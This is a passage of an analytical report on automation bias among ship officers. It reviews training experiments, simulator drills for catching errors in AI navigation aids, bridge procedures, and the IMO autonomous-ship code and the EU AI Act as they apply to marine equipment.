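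Students who caught the aid's wrong diagnosis had opened 89% of the relevant readings when the aid was right, while those who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened 49%. The habit of verifying diagnoses evidently mattered, and experiencing missed alarms had not built it.

### Why the lesson does not carry over

To catch a missed alarm, an officer has to look around when nothing on the screen calls for it, whereas catching wrong advice requires testing a recommendation the aid has already made. An officer who has practised finding yachts that the tracker missed may therefore scan the horizon more between alarms, but still accept a recommended turn without asking where the other ship's speed came from.

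Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which the aid gave trainees wrong diagnoses instead. These trainees later verified the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely, than people who had only received a warning, but they didn't check more while the aid was silent. About a fifth of the 24 people in the experiment still followed a wrong diagnosis at the end, too few to show whether the training had prevented any such errors.

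Another team trained 45 people for three and a half hours on a simulated process-control plant. Some had an automatic repair system that never failed, others had one that misdiagnosed faults, and the rest had one that missed faults. A week later, everyone worked for three hours and encountered both kinds of failure. Those who had trained with missed faults were very prone to automation bias when the system gave a wrong diagnosis. Across the experiment, wrong diagnoses led to many more automation-bias errors than missed faults did.

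Training with missed alarms alone might make people more willing to follow wrong advice. In the drone experiment by Jackson and colleagues, people complied more with warnings from an aid that tended to miss conflicts. People who learn that an aid misses conflicts may conclude that they can trust the alarms it does raise. None of the training experiments tested this explanation directly, but it is a good reason to include both missed alarms and wrong advice in a course.

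The 45 trainees left training with different levels of trust, depending on which system they had used, but these differences disappeared during the test. This is another reason not to judge a course by trainees' trust ratings.

Training also risks teaching too much distrust. The aid in Berlin missed a fifth of the faults in training, while a good radar tracker fails far less often. Instructors need to explain that failures are made unusually frequent in training so that trainees can practise finding them. They also need to judge trainees on whether they check the advice, since rejecting it without checking is no better than accepting it that way.

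### A five-minute video before the watch

The most direct maritime evidence comes from Newcastle University, where researchers had already found that many officers and cadets failed to notice a drifting gyrocompass. For *Investigating the Impact of Seafarer Training in the Autonomous Shipping Era* (2025), they recruited 30 qualified officers and 30 cadets, all with at least a year at sea. Half of each group watched a five-minute video about situational awareness, automation bias and complacency, and how to counteract the latter two. The others watched a video of the same length about the autopilot, ECDIS and radar, and how they might support autonomous ships.

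Each participant then kept a 30-minute watch alone in a simulator, with paperwork to complete and routine alarms every five minutes. After twelve and a half minutes, the gyrocompass began to drift as in the earlier experiment, though by only 1° a minute. An off-track alarm sounded twelve and a half minutes after the drift began, leaving five minutes to react.

According to the paper, 50% of those who watched the video on behaviour noticed the fault, compared with 10% of those who watched the technical one. Those percentages would mean 15 people and 3 people. But the paper also reports that 40% of the successful officers in the technical group reacted before the alarm, which is impossible with fewer than five successes. Twenty-one people wrote the fault in the log. If the same number noticed it, the split may have been 16 to 5, which would still be a large gap and unlikely to be due to chance.

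Every participant in the experiment watched a video, so it cannot rule out that the technical video did harm. That video described how familiar equipment could become the basis of autonomous navigation, and may have left people more confident in the equipment. In the Newcastle team's earlier experiment, in which nobody watched a video, 15 of 50 participants (30%) reacted to the compass fault. That is about midway between the rates of the two groups in 2025. The comparison is rough, because the compass drifted three times as fast in the earlier exercise and participants had less time to respond.

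These results don't show that officers can do without technical knowledge, because a video about the future uses of radar is very different from a lesson on how radar fails. Technical knowledge may also matter more after an officer has noticed a problem. Fifteen people from the behaviour group and three from the technical group called the captain. All three from the technical group then switched the autopilot to a second gyrocompass that was still working, but only five of the fifteen from the behaviour group did. Only three participants in the whole study completed every step that the researchers required for a correct diagnosis. These numbers are very small, but they are consistent with the idea that behavioural training helps people notice a fault and technical training helps them deal with it.

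The success of the video seems to conflict with the Berlin experiment, in which most students who had received only a warning overlooked the first missed alarm. Timing may explain the difference, since the navigators heard about complacency minutes before a half-hour exercise and probably guessed what the researchers were looking for. The Newcastle team acknowledges that an officer would normally start a watch long after any training and recommends testing people after an hour, a day and a week.

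A short reminder at the start of a watch would cost almost nothing, so a company could reasonably try one before the evidence is complete. But officers who saw the same video every night would probably soon stop listening.

### Practising without the aid

Concern about lost manual skill has a longer history in aviation than in shipping. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots could mostly still control the aircraft by hand and scan the instruments, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks of manual flight, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising a failed instrument.

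If navigators are similar, an officer who has relied on a collision-avoidance aid for years will still be able to steer a ship, but may struggle to work out which ship in a crowded strait is the main danger. Practising only ship handling would miss the skill most at risk.

The life-support experiments suggest that checking an aid's work can provide practice. Students who used an aid for several hours improved at diagnosing faults by hand about as much as students who had worked without one. But those whose aid also carried out the repairs did not improve at stabilising the system by hand, whereas students with less automated aids did. This is probably because all the students with aids had checked the diagnoses, but the most automated aid had stabilised the system for its users. An officer who works out whether a recommended turn is safe is likewise practising judgement as well as guarding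 against an error.

Officers can practise this way at sea without switching off a useful safeguard. Once a watch, in good visibility, the officer could choose a ship, take bearings, and write down how it will pass and what to do about it before looking at the adviser's output. An officer who keeps two watches a day for 200 days a year would practise 400 times, twice as often as the junior officer with an adviser in the earlier hypothetical case.

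Casner's study does not establish how often such skills need refreshing, because it compared pilots with different habits instead of assigning them different practice intervals. The interval needed probably also varies by skill. The aerospace engineer van Paassen (2024) argues that operators will still need simulator training with automation and equipment failures when their workplaces adopt AI, so a company has to plan for repeated sessions rather than a single course when the software arrives.

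### What a certificate requires

The mandatory part of the code to the international convention on seafarers' training (STCW) requires officers of the watch to know "the dangers of over-reliance" on ECDIS, and has a similar entry for ARPA. It also requires them to know bridge resource management, which covers allocating tasks, communicating, speaking up and maintaining situational awareness. IMO publishes model courses on these subjects that training colleges can adapt.

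But a warning is enough to teach the dangers of over-reliance, and the students in Berlin had received one. The requirement would be stronger if each officer had to find an unannounced fault in an aid during a realistic exercise. The IMO could add such a test through the comprehensive review of the convention that it began in the early 2020s.

Colleges already have much of the equipment. British courses in navigational aids, equipment and simulator training use simulators to build core skills. The UK Hydrographic Office (2026) reports that the Maritime and Coastguard Agency is also introducing a "digital first" approach to cadet training, with new syllabuses on digital charts and modern navigation systems. Cadets used to learn on paper charts before moving to electronic ones. Starting with ECDIS should help them understand its settings better, but plotting by hand taught them to work out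 a position without a screen. A digital syllabus will need to provide that practice in some other way.

General certificates also leave officers to learn the particular system on each ship. In one survey of seafarers, 62% felt they needed more than a day to become fully familiar with a ship's systems. More than half said their company gave them less than ten hours for this before making them responsible for the ship's safety.

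### What 5,000 assessments measure

New data show how much certified officers know about ECDIS. The insurer NorthStandard launched an online assessment for its members in February 2024, and *ETA Report Offers First Ever Industry Benchmark of ECDIS Knowledge* (2026) announces findings from more than 5,000 completed assessments. Crew members answer multiple-choice questions and can retake the assessment as often as they like, according to gCaptain's *NorthStandard ECDIS Training Assessment Provides Platform For Best Practice*. The number of people assessed may therefore be well below 5,000.

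Marine Link's *Many Bridge Teams Struggle with ECDIS Functions* (2026) reports that two-thirds of bridge teams could not identify updates to their electronic charts, and nearly half did not prioritize the correct chart scale when planning. The first figure should be treated with some caution because Safety4Sea's *ECDIS knowledge gaps exposed* (2026) gives nearly two-thirds in one place but elsewhere reports that about one-third did not understand chart updates and related features. It also reports that half of respondents struggled to tell alarms from lesser alerts.

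Most of these findings concern officers' knowledge. An officer who doesn't understand the safety contour may set it wrongly, and the UK Hydrographic Office points out that alarms may then sound too often or not at all. That officer could check everything conscientiously and still run aground. An over-reliant officer, by contrast, knows that a route check can miss a hazard but accepts a clean result without looking at the chart.

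Safety4Sea also reports that many bridge teams relied too heavily on automatic route checks, and that some respondents believed GPS to be completely accurate. This belief is a knowledge gap that would lead directly to over-reliance. The finding about route checks is plausible, given what happened on *Kea Trader* and other ships, but a multiple-choice test records only what people say they would do, so it cannot show whether they look at the chart at the end of a long day in port.

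A trainer can separate the two problems by asking an officer a written question about a fault and later including the same fault in a simulator exercise, run once with the aid and once without it.

| Written question | Exercise with the aid | Exercise without the aid | Likely problem | Most suitable training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Misses the problem | Misses the problem | Lack of knowledge | How the equipment works |
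| Right | Misses the problem | Finds it | Over-reliance | Experience of failures |
| Right | Misses the problem | Misses the problem | Weak skill, or too much else to do | Practice, or a lighter workload |

The exercise without the aid shows whether the officer missed a problem because of over-reliance or would have missed it anyway. The Newcastle compass experiments lacked this comparison. The two exercises need different ships and positions, because an officer who recognises the situation will know where to look.

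Knowledge appears to improve with repeated testing. Sea and Job reports that scores rose by an average of 10% between first and second attempts, and that members had submitted more than 7,000 assessments by mid-2026. Some of the gain may come from remembering the questions, and those who chose to retake the test may have been unusually keen. One member, the shipping group Angelicoussis, uses the assessment before and after its ECDIS course. Comparing its officers with others who took the test twice without a course in between would show how much of the improvement the course caused.

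### A simulator exercise, from briefing to debriefing

*A Bridge Crew's AI Alert Must Become a Judgment Drill* (Tsipursky, November 2026) proposes an exercise in which an AI assistant gives a reassuring summary of the traffic and the instructor then supplies a conflicting observation from another source. The trainee has to explain the conflict before deciding what to believe. Tsipursky leaves out the details of a collision scenario because he thinks qualified mariners should supply them.

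Telling trainees about the conflict makes the task easier than on a real watch, where they have to notice it themselves. A fuller version could give them time to find the evidence before anyone points it out. It could use the crossing from the first section, in which the other ship is 6 miles away on a bearing of 045° and the two ships will collide in about 21 minutes. The other ship is making 12 knots but broadcasting 10 over AIS, so the assistant, which relies on AIS, predicts that they will pass 0.54 miles apart.

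In the briefing, the instructor explains what data the assistant uses and the company's rules for calling the master. The instructor also tells the trainee that the equipment may fail during the session, but not when or how. The trainee then takes over a night watch in clear weather, with a form to fill in and radio calls to answer.

| Minute | What happens | What the instructor records |
|---|---|---|
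| 0 | The assistant describes the crossing ship as routine and gives a CPA of 0.54 miles | Whether the trainee looks up the source of the speed |
| 1–6 | Radar shows the other ship making 12 knots, and the trainee can take compass bearings | Each check and when it took place |
| 6 | If the trainee has not reacted, the lookout reports that the other ship's lights are not drawing ahead or astern | What the trainee does to resolve the conflict |
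| 10 | The ships are 3.2 miles apart and the bearing is still 045°, though it would be about 049° if the assistant were right | Whether the trainee recognises the risk of collision |
| 12 | A 30° turn to starboard would still give a CPA of about 0.7 miles | Whether the trainee has acted |
| 14 | The same turn would give only about half a mile | The instructor stops the exercise if the trainee has not acted |

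The distances assume the ship turns instantly. A real ship takes time to respond, so minute 12 is a better deadline than minute 14, and a slow, heavily loaded ship would need an even earlier one.

The instructor should score checking, noticing and acting separately. Because own ship has to give way in this crossing anyway, a trainee may make a large turn to starboard in good time without realising that the speed is wrong. That is good seamanship and deserves credit, but it doesn't show that the trainee can catch the assistant's errors. Another trainee may take three bearings, write down 045° each time and carry on without noticing that the bearing hasn't changed.

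To detect this, the instructor can hide the displays when the exercise ends and ask for the last two bearings and the other ship's speed. Only then does the debriefing begin. It can follow the four points that Tsipursky wants instructors to examine:

- What did the summary claim? It claimed that the ships would pass 0.54 miles apart.
- What observations would confirm or contradict it? Radar gives an independent speed, and a series of bearings would show a drift if the ships were going to pass clear.
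- What was still unknown? At minute 6, the trainee could not yet be sure which speed was right or whether the other ship would turn.
- When did the matter need to go to the master? Company procedures should settle this, and a steady bearing that contradicts the display is a sensible trigger.

Finally, the instructor replays the exercise and shows the trainee where the wrong speed came from. Trainees who turned early for another reason need this explanation as much as those who missed the fault, because otherwise they would count the exercise as another time the assistant worked.

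### Keeping trainees from expecting the fault

After one exercise with a wrong AIS speed, a trainee will suspect every AIS speed in the next. If the assistant is wrong every time, the trainee can also get full marks by rejecting all its recommendations. A set of eight exercises could avoid both problems. In five, the assistant is right, and in one of those the lookout is mistaken because he has been watching a different ship. In one of the other three, the assistant uses a wrong speed, in another it fails to mention a yacht, and in the third it recommends a turn towards shallow water.

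A trainee who always accepts the assistant's assessment would be right in five of the eight exercises, and one who always rejects it would be right in three. To do better, the trainee has to look at the evidence. As in tests of displays, the instructor should report results separately for exercises in which the assistant was right and those in which it was wrong.

The three faults require different checks, which matters because learning about one kind of failure did not protect people against another in the laboratory. The order of the faults should be random and differ between trainees, since trainees will talk to each other. Some sessions should contain no fault. A college could also keep one kind of fault out of its lessons and use it only in the final test, to find out whether trainees have learned to check an aid or only to recognise familiar faults.

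*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) is about using drills to monitor dependence on AI in general. Drills for navigators should be run in a simulator. An instructor who fed false positions into a working ship's navigation systems could cause the accident the drill was meant to prevent. Doing so would also teach officers that a strange reading might just be a test.

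### Testing the lesson months later

An officer may use an adviser for months between courses, so a test at the end of training is poor evidence of what the officer will retain. The process-control experiment tested participants a week after training, which is still a short delay compared with a contract at sea.

A company could randomly assign officers to failure training or to the same number of hours of ordinary simulator exercises. It could then give some officers from each group a surprise test after three months and the others after six, using faults they had not met before. Each officer should take the test only once, because the test also gives them experience of a failure. In Berlin, students who had only received a warning caught up after one missed alarm. If officers took the test twice, the second result would partly measure what they had learned from the first.

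If half of the officers with ordinary training miss the fault, the company would need about 90 officers in each group at each interval, or roughly 360 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a reduction to 30%. With 20 in each group, it could expect to detect only a difference as large as the one between the two Newcastle videos. Few companies could release 360 officers for an experiment, but several could use the same exercises and pool their results.

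The company could also use the results to decide when to schedule a refresher. If trained officers did much better than the others after three months but no better after six, the company would need to repeat the training within six months. If neither group caught the fault at three months, repeating the same training more often might not help, and the company would do better to change the training or stop depending on officers to catch that fault.

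## Which bridge procedures and regulations reduce over-reliance?

Procedures help most when they make an officer use evidence that the aid did not supply. In the main experiment on crews, neither adding a second person nor reminding crews to verify measurably changed the number of errors. Regulation has added little protection so far. IMO's new code for autonomous ships is voluntary, and the article of the EU's AI Act that mentions automation bias does not apply directly to marine equipment.

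| Procedure | Problem it targets | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Forming a plan before seeing the advice | Following a wrong recommendation | A minute or so, and some good advice rejected |
| Checking a source with different inputs | Wrong data behind a display | Attention taken from other ships |
| Taking compass bearings by eye | A wrong course or speed for another ship | Several minutes, and it needs a clear view |
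| Stating reasons aloud | A conclusion that nobody else has examined | Interruptions on a busy bridge |
| Calling the master at set points | Waiting too long to resolve a doubt | The master's rest |
| Posting a second lookout | Dangers that raise no alarm | Another person's working hours |
| Using a watch alarm | An officer who is asleep or absent | Frequent resets |

### Deciding before the software does

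The airline pilots who drew their own routes round storms thought more about errors in the forecast than those who saw a suggested route from the start. This is a reason to hide a manoeuvre adviser's track until the officer has chosen a plan. The 24-minute limit used in the Gothenburg trials would give an officer time to choose one. But an adviser that detects a danger late should show its advice at once.

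Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested the effect of this order in *Who Goes First?* (2022). Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for abnormalities in X-rays with an AI tool, either seeing its findings from the start or recording a provisional answer first. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They spent no longer on the task, but they found the AI less useful. When they disagreed with it, they were less likely to seek a colleague's opinion.

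Answering first therefore made the radiologists more independent of the AI, but apparently no better at telling its good advice from its bad. That could still be worthwhile on a bridge, where following wrong advice can do far more harm than rejecting good advice. But an officer who has committed to a plan may defend it. A company should tell its officers to look for more evidence whenever their plan and the advice differ, and not to accept either by default.

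Procedures can lead people to rely on automation too much or too little. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the US Army's management of its Patriot missile system, which favoured the automation, with the US Navy's management of its AEGIS system, which favoured human judgement. In the Patriot case, people followed wrong directions from the system, while in the AEGIS case, a bias against the system caused harm.

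### Two people, one display

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 144 students, 48 alone and 96 in pairs, flew a simple simulation with an aid that announced events needing a response. The aid missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid could fail and that their gauges and map were always right. In each pair, one student worked the controls while the other helped to monitor and did multiplication problems.

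On average, the students missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, who published the experiment in 2000, reported that pairs and individuals were equally likely to make each kind of error. If two people monitored independently and each missed 31% of the events, both would miss only about 10% of them, or 0.6 of the six. The multiplication task may have distracted the second student, though a second person on a bridge often has other work too. Each student may also have made less effort because someone else was also monitoring, which psychologists call social loafing.

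Half of the students saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid, but it made no difference. Telling students during training that they must verify each instruction didn't help either. The only training that helped explained omission and commission errors and how to prevent them. Students who received it followed 2.59 wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

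Two people who read the same display do not provide two independent checks, even if both are attentive. Suppose that in 10,000 encounters an officer misreads a correct display 100 times, and the display itself is wrong 50 times. A second person who read the same display equally well would catch 99 of the misreadings but none of the display errors, leaving 51 errors. A second person who took compass bearings instead, and caught only 80% of all the errors, would leave 30.

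A useful check therefore needs a different source of data, whether or not a different person makes it. The hourly plots on *Royal Majesty* did not use one. A company could list the inputs of each aid on the bridge, so that officers know which instruments they can use to check it independently. Accident reports show what happens without such a check, but not how many accidents it would prevent.

The argument for taking compass bearings by eye is based more on geometry than on trials comparing officers who do and don't take them. Officers usually read these bearings from a repeater of the gyrocompass, so if the gyrocompass drifts, as it did in the Newcastle exercises, the bearings will be wrong too. Comparing the gyrocompass with the magnetic compass once an hour would reveal a large drift, but not until the next comparison.

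### Having to answer for the decision

In another experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some students they would have to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. These students made fewer omission and commission errors than the others. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (2017), Shah and Bliss had 52 students identify targets with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, unless the researchers had made them accountable.

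The results for professionals are less encouraging. In a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues, making airline pilots accountable had no significant effect. The pilots may have already felt so responsible that an experimenter's request added little. Those who said they felt accountable for their performance did check more and make fewer errors, and *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) had already reported that people who felt accountable checked more. But careful people may both feel accountable and check more, so these findings don't show that a company can instil the habit of checking by demanding explanations.

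Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, points out that the earlier experiments had a researcher present as an authority figure, and that nobody knows how long the effect lasts. In Wilkins's experiment, 40 participants played a game with an automated partner, and 20 of them expected an interview afterward. Those 20 shared resources differently from the others, even with no authority figure in the room. The experiment did not test whether participants caught the partner's errors.

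A shipping company could apply the idea by choosing a few ordinary encounters at random from each voyage and asking the officer what evidence supported each decision. It would have to ask about safe encounters as well as alarming ones, or officers would learn only to avoid attention. Such reviews can also reduce trust. The Nautical Institute's *STEER Project* (2026), an interview about its research on technology at sea, describes seafarers as cautious about live cameras and voyage recordings on the bridge.

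### Speaking up and calling the master

Stating a reason aloud may not improve the speaker's own judgement. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and Helversen (2017) asked people to justify a random selection of their judgements. In two experiments, this made people less confident but no more accurate.

On a bridge, the benefit is more likely to come from someone who hears the reason and can contradict it. Christie (2026), in *Maritime Training*, contrasts "Something doesn't look right" with a message that gives an observation, its significance and a proposed next step. For a crossing ship, an officer might say that its bearing has stayed at 045° for six minutes, that the display is therefore probably wrong, and that they need to turn to starboard now. A lookout can object that the ship has just altered course, but an officer alone on watch has nobody to raise that objection. Christie designs training of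 this kind and reports no measured effect on safety.

Officers don't have to decide whether a doubt is serious enough to wake the master if the company has fixed when they must call. A company could require a call whenever a steady bearing contradicts the displayed CPA, or when the officer's plan differs from the adviser's and the officer cannot explain why within three minutes. The evidence, which comes from accidents, is mixed. *El Faro*'s mates called their captain, but he kept to his course. A call also takes time, so the procedure must make clear that the officer should act by the deadline even if the master has not arrived.

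Any of these steps can become a formality. If an adviser is right 999 times in 1,000, an officer who ticks "advice verified" without looking will produce the same record as one who checks, and nearly always the same outcome. The "Verify" prompt in Skitka's experiment had a similar weakness. It appeared with both right and wrong instructions, so it gave no clue about when to look harder. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* calls this kind of human review "procedural theater".

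A checklist is harder to complete without looking outside if it requires information the aid does not display, such as two visual bearings and the time of each. The next line can have a space to record whether the bearing has changed. Keeping the list short also matters, because every extra line takes attention from the traffic.

### Nine minutes with three other vessels

Own ship is heading north at 12 knots in clear daylight. One ship is 6 miles away on a bearing of 045° and heading west at 12 knots, so own ship must give way to it. Another is 8 miles away on a bearing of 315° and heading east at 12 knots, and it should give way to own ship. Both are on collision courses with own ship, the first about 21 minutes away and the second about 28. A fishing boat without AIS has stopped about 4 miles away on a bearing of 022°, and the radar tracker has not picked it up.

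| Minute | What the officer does |
|---|---|
| 0–1 | Looks outside and at the radar, takes bearings of both ships, and plans a large turn to starboard that also clears the fishing boat |
| 2 | Opens the adviser, which recommends 30° to starboard, and checks which vessels it has included |
| 3 | Calls the master if the difference between plan and advice is still unexplained |
| 5 | Takes the bearings again and finds them unchanged |
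| 6 | Turns 60° to starboard |
| 9 | Checks that the first ship's bearing has moved from 045° to about 035°, and that the fishing boat will pass clear |

The next table gives the predicted CPA with each vessel, in miles, for different actions at minute 6, assuming that turns are instantaneous and the other vessels keep their course and speed.

| Own ship's action | Ship from starboard | Ship from port | Fishing boat |
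|---|---|---|---|
| Holds course and speed | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Turns 30° to starboard, as advised | 1.1 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Turns 60° to starboard | 2.2 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| Slows steadily to 6 knots over ten minutes | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The recommended turn clears both ships that the adviser is tracking but points own ship straight at the fishing boat. A second officer who read only the adviser's display would see two satisfactory distances and agree with the turn. An officer who had first looked outside and made a plan would have a reason to ask why the recommended turn is smaller than the planned one.

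The officer cannot tell exactly how close the first ship will come from five minutes of bearings, but the 60° turn would still leave about 2 miles if that ship were making 10 knots instead of 12. Meeting the deadline matters more than further precision, because if the officer waited until minute 12, the same turn would clear the fishing boat by less than half a mile. A real ship takes time to turn, so its officer would have to start earlier. If the water were too shallow for the turn, the officer's next choice would be to slow down, provided the engine could respond in time.

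### Can the bridge be empty?

A watch alarm sounds unless the officer presses a button, or otherwise shows activity, within a set interval of 3 to 12 minutes. If nobody on the bridge responds, it sounds elsewhere for the master or another officer about half a minute later. At the longest setting, a ship moving at 12 knots could travel 2.5 nautical miles before anyone off the bridge heard the alarm. The alarm guards against sleep and absence, but not against over-reliance in an officer who is awake, who can press the button while watching videos on a phone.

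A second lookout can notice things that no instrument has detected, such as the fishing boat in the example. The crew experiment is weak evidence against lookouts, because both students in a pair watched the same screen, whereas a lookout mainly watches the sea. But someone still has to act on what the lookout reports, which the second officer on *Royal Majesty* did not do.

Some developers propose removing the watchkeeper for part of the voyage. In Laursen's article, Kalevi Tervo of ABB describes quiet watches on the open sea as an "automation sweet spot". The bridge could be left unattended during these watches as long as defined conditions held, and the crew could rest. Tervo's view draws partly on interviews with seafarers for a research project led by the Finnish research centre VTT.

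There is good evidence that people keep watch poorly when little happens, so having someone on the bridge is clearly not enough. The UK accident investigators warned in their 2025 report that under-stimulated people find other things to do, and the officer on *Priscilla* did so. In the first Newcastle compass exercise, most participants never reacted to the fault.

The evidence that a machine would do better alone is much weaker. Orca AI's reported drop in close encounters was on ships with officers on the bridge. Laursen also says that the equipment maker Anschütz tested its collision-avoidance system in more than 250 scenarios and reported excellent results. But even 250 independent scenarios without a failure could not rule out a failure rate of about 1%. In simulator trials by another developer, Robosys Automation, the software's courses fell in the middle of the range that human navigators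 chose. That is reassuring about routine choices, but it doesn't show what happens when a sensor fails.

Seafarers' organisations reply that judgement, recovery and accountability need a person present. On judgement, Tervo accepts that people perform undocumented tasks and use their initiative, while automation works only within its defined limits. For example, a lookout may recognise an odd group of lights as one vessel towing another, even if neither vessel matches anything in a camera system's training data.

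An off-duty officer called to the bridge needs time to recover the situation. Suppose the officer needs eight minutes to wake, reach the bridge and understand the traffic, and then wants 12 minutes to manoeuvre. At 15 knots, the ship covers 5 miles in those 20 minutes. The electronic lookout would therefore have to detect a stopped yacht reliably at 5 miles, and farther away if the yacht were approaching. Officers' rest might also improve less than developers hope, because alarms already disturb crews on ships with unattended engine rooms.

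The Nautical Institute holds that technology has changed seafarers' tasks but has not fundamentally changed their responsibility. A master who was asleep when the software made a mistake would still have to answer for it. This is a strong objection to the present division of responsibility, though it would be weaker if the law held the manufacturer or the company responsible for decisions made while the bridge was empty.

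Both sides have an interest in the result, since developers sell the equipment and unions represent people whose jobs it could replace. A trial could settle part of the dispute without leaving any bridge empty. Officers would keep their normal watch while the system silently recorded when it would have called someone. Researchers could then count how many dangers the officers noticed first, how many the system detected first, and how often an officer called from a cabin would have arrived too late.

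### What the autonomous-ship code asks of people

IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) took effect on 1 July 2026, but states don't have to apply it. The code covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026).

The code applies to a ship only if its technology operates autonomously or remotely and augments or replaces work the crew would otherwise do, and if the flag state considers the existing rules impracticable or insufficient. A conventional ship whose officer only receives advice on manoeuvres would normally fall outside it.

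In March 2025 the international federations of shipmasters and transport workers, the Nautical Institute and four European states submitted *Proposed Amendments to chapter 15 (Human Element) of the MASS Code* (2025), a new text for that part of the draft. The adopted code has no chapter of that name, but it covers people's work in several places:

- A human master must be responsible for the ship in every mode of operation. If anyone is on board, the master should be there too.
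- Crew and remote operators should be able to understand the system's outputs, verify its decisions and override it. They should have "ample time" to grasp the situation before taking control.
- The master must approve a voyage plan and verify that it is correct before the navigation system uses it.
- Where practicable, one situation should produce no more than one alert.
- Companies should design watchkeeping duties so that people stay attentive.

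These provisions address the right problems but leave the hardest part to flag states. The code doesn't specify how many minutes count as "ample time". It also calls for people to be "always able and prepared" to take over from autonomous functions, but the experiments on monitoring give reason to doubt that they can be. A flag state could require a company to show in a simulator how many of its operators notice an unannounced fault, and how quickly.

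The code lets remote operators keep the watch from shore, but it does not clearly permit an unattended bridge with everyone on board asleep. It still calls for "an appropriate and effective watch", and a company that wanted no one watching, on board or ashore, would have to persuade its flag state that an electronic lookout met that description.

The code also calls for records detailed enough to reconstruct automated decisions, kept for at least 30 days. Investigators could use them to find out when a system was wrong and whether anyone noticed, even on voyages that ended safely.

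IMO plans to learn from the voluntary code before making it binding. It expects to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030, which would enter into force on 1 January 2032, according to its *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (2026). Several delegations thought those dates unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026). The working group ran out of time to design the trial period, so the committee invited proposals for its December 2026 session. Those proposals could include a standard way to report faults that operators missed.

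Until then, the COLREGs and the STCW convention still apply on conventional ships. The mandatory International Safety Management Code requires companies to have procedures for important work on board, and auditors check them. If a company adds "form a plan before opening the adviser" to those procedures, its officers have a rule that auditors can check.

### Why the EU's AI Act stops short of the bridge

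Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on a system's output, which the Act calls automation bias.

The article does not apply directly to marine equipment. The Act, as adopted in 2024, lists the EU's Marine Equipment Directive in section B of its first annex. Article 2 exempts high-risk systems in products covered by the laws in that section from most of the Act, including Article 14. Another provision amends the directive to require the European Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it adopts technical specifications and testing standards for marine equipment that uses AI as a safety component. The requirement on automation bias can therefore apply to bridge equipment only through those specifications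 and standards.

The directive covers equipment that international conventions require ships to carry and flag states to approve, such as radar and ECDIS, so it may not cover a manoeuvre adviser or route optimiser sold as an optional extra. The Act separately lists high-risk uses of AI, but its entry on critical infrastructure mentions road traffic and not shipping. Unless another entry applied, the maker of an adviser outside the directive would have no duty under Article 14, even though the adviser recommends a turn and the approved radar only shows the other ship.
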